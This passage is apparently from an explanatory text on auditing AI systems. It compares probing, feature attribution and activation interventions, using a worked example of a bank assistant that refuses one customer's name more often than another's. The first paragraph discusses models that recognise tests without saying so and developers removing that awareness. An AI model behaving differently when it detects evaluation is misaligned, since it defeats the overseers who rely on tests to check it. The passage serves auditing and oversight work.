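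Such counts miss cases where a model recognises a test but doesn't mention it. A developer with the weights can look for a direction in the activations that tracks awareness of tests, weaken or remove it, and run the test again. Li and colleagues report that Anthropic described this kind of intervention in its April 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.7, and that it changed safety-relevant behaviour. This is good support for Casper and colleagues' position, because an auditor who can only query a model can't switch off its recognition of a test. As with steering for gender, the developer also needs to check that the edit didn't change the behaviour for an unrelated reason.

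This kind of intervention differs from attribution over internal features, which estimates how much each feature contributes to an output without changing the model. A simple version multiplies the feature's activation *aₖ* by the gradient of the output with respect to it:

*φₖ = aₖ · ∂f/∂aₖ*

Suppose a feature that tracks awareness of tests has an activation of 3, and the refusal score rises by 0.2 for each unit of that feature. Its attribution is 3 × 0.2 = 0.6. This suggests that awareness of the test contributed to the refusal, but it doesn't show which words in the prompt activated the feature. To find those words, the developer would have to do a separate calculation that attributes the feature's activation to the input. Both results are estimates, which the developer can check by removing the feature or changing the words.

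### Combining the two methods

These limits suggest that an auditor should probe first, use attribution to form hypotheses, and then confirm each hypothesis with new probes. This order is a proposal, not an established procedure. Cen and Alur argue for querying the system first and then deciding what further access the audit needs. Casper and colleagues argue for combining methods, and note that people tend to find more weaknesses with a combination of attacks than with a single one. Neither paper argues for the whole sequence.

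The bank's auditor would begin by using ordinary customer accounts to send messages that differ only in the name. If this is her only test and she uses the usual 5% significance threshold, she needs about 550 messages per name to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between refusal rates of 12% and 18%. If the bank has also given her a special account for the audit, she should send some of the same messages through it. If the results differ by more than chance would explain, the special account may not be getting the same service as customers, and she would have to resolve the discrepancy before relying on that account.

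Suppose the assistant refuses Lakshmi more often, but only in some conversations. The auditor could compute attributions for one of these to look for a reason. With text-only access, scoring every token separately could take tens of thousands of calls. The auditor could instead score six features of the conversation, such as the name, the size of the fee and the age of the account. That takes seven versions of the conversation, or 3,500 calls at 500 answers per version. With access to the weights, the auditor could score every token with far less computation, but the system tested might differ from the one people use.

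If the account's age gets a high score, she might suspect that the assistant treats Lakshmi worse only when the account is new. To test this, she would write new messages and send each in four versions, one for each combination of name and account age. She needs new messages because the attribution may have picked out something peculiar to the old one, or the high score may have arisen by chance.

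Suppose the assistant refuses 24% of Lakshmi's messages and 12% of Emily's when the account is new, and 13% and 12% when it is old. The gap is 12 points for new accounts and 1 point for old ones. With 500 independent calls per version, the 11-point difference between these gaps is about 3.5 standard errors from zero, which is strong evidence for the auditor's hypothesis. If the gaps had been about the same, the auditor would have had no good reason to blame the account's age, however high its attribution score.

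She can skip attribution if she already has a specific cause in mind. She shouldn't drop a suspicion because of a low score, since a feature can score zero when another part of the message would have the same effect. Casper and colleagues also warn that attributions can be deliberately made misleading. After confirming a fault, she should keep the probes that revealed it and rerun them regularly, because the provider or the bank can change the weights, the system prompt or the steering rules without renaming the product.
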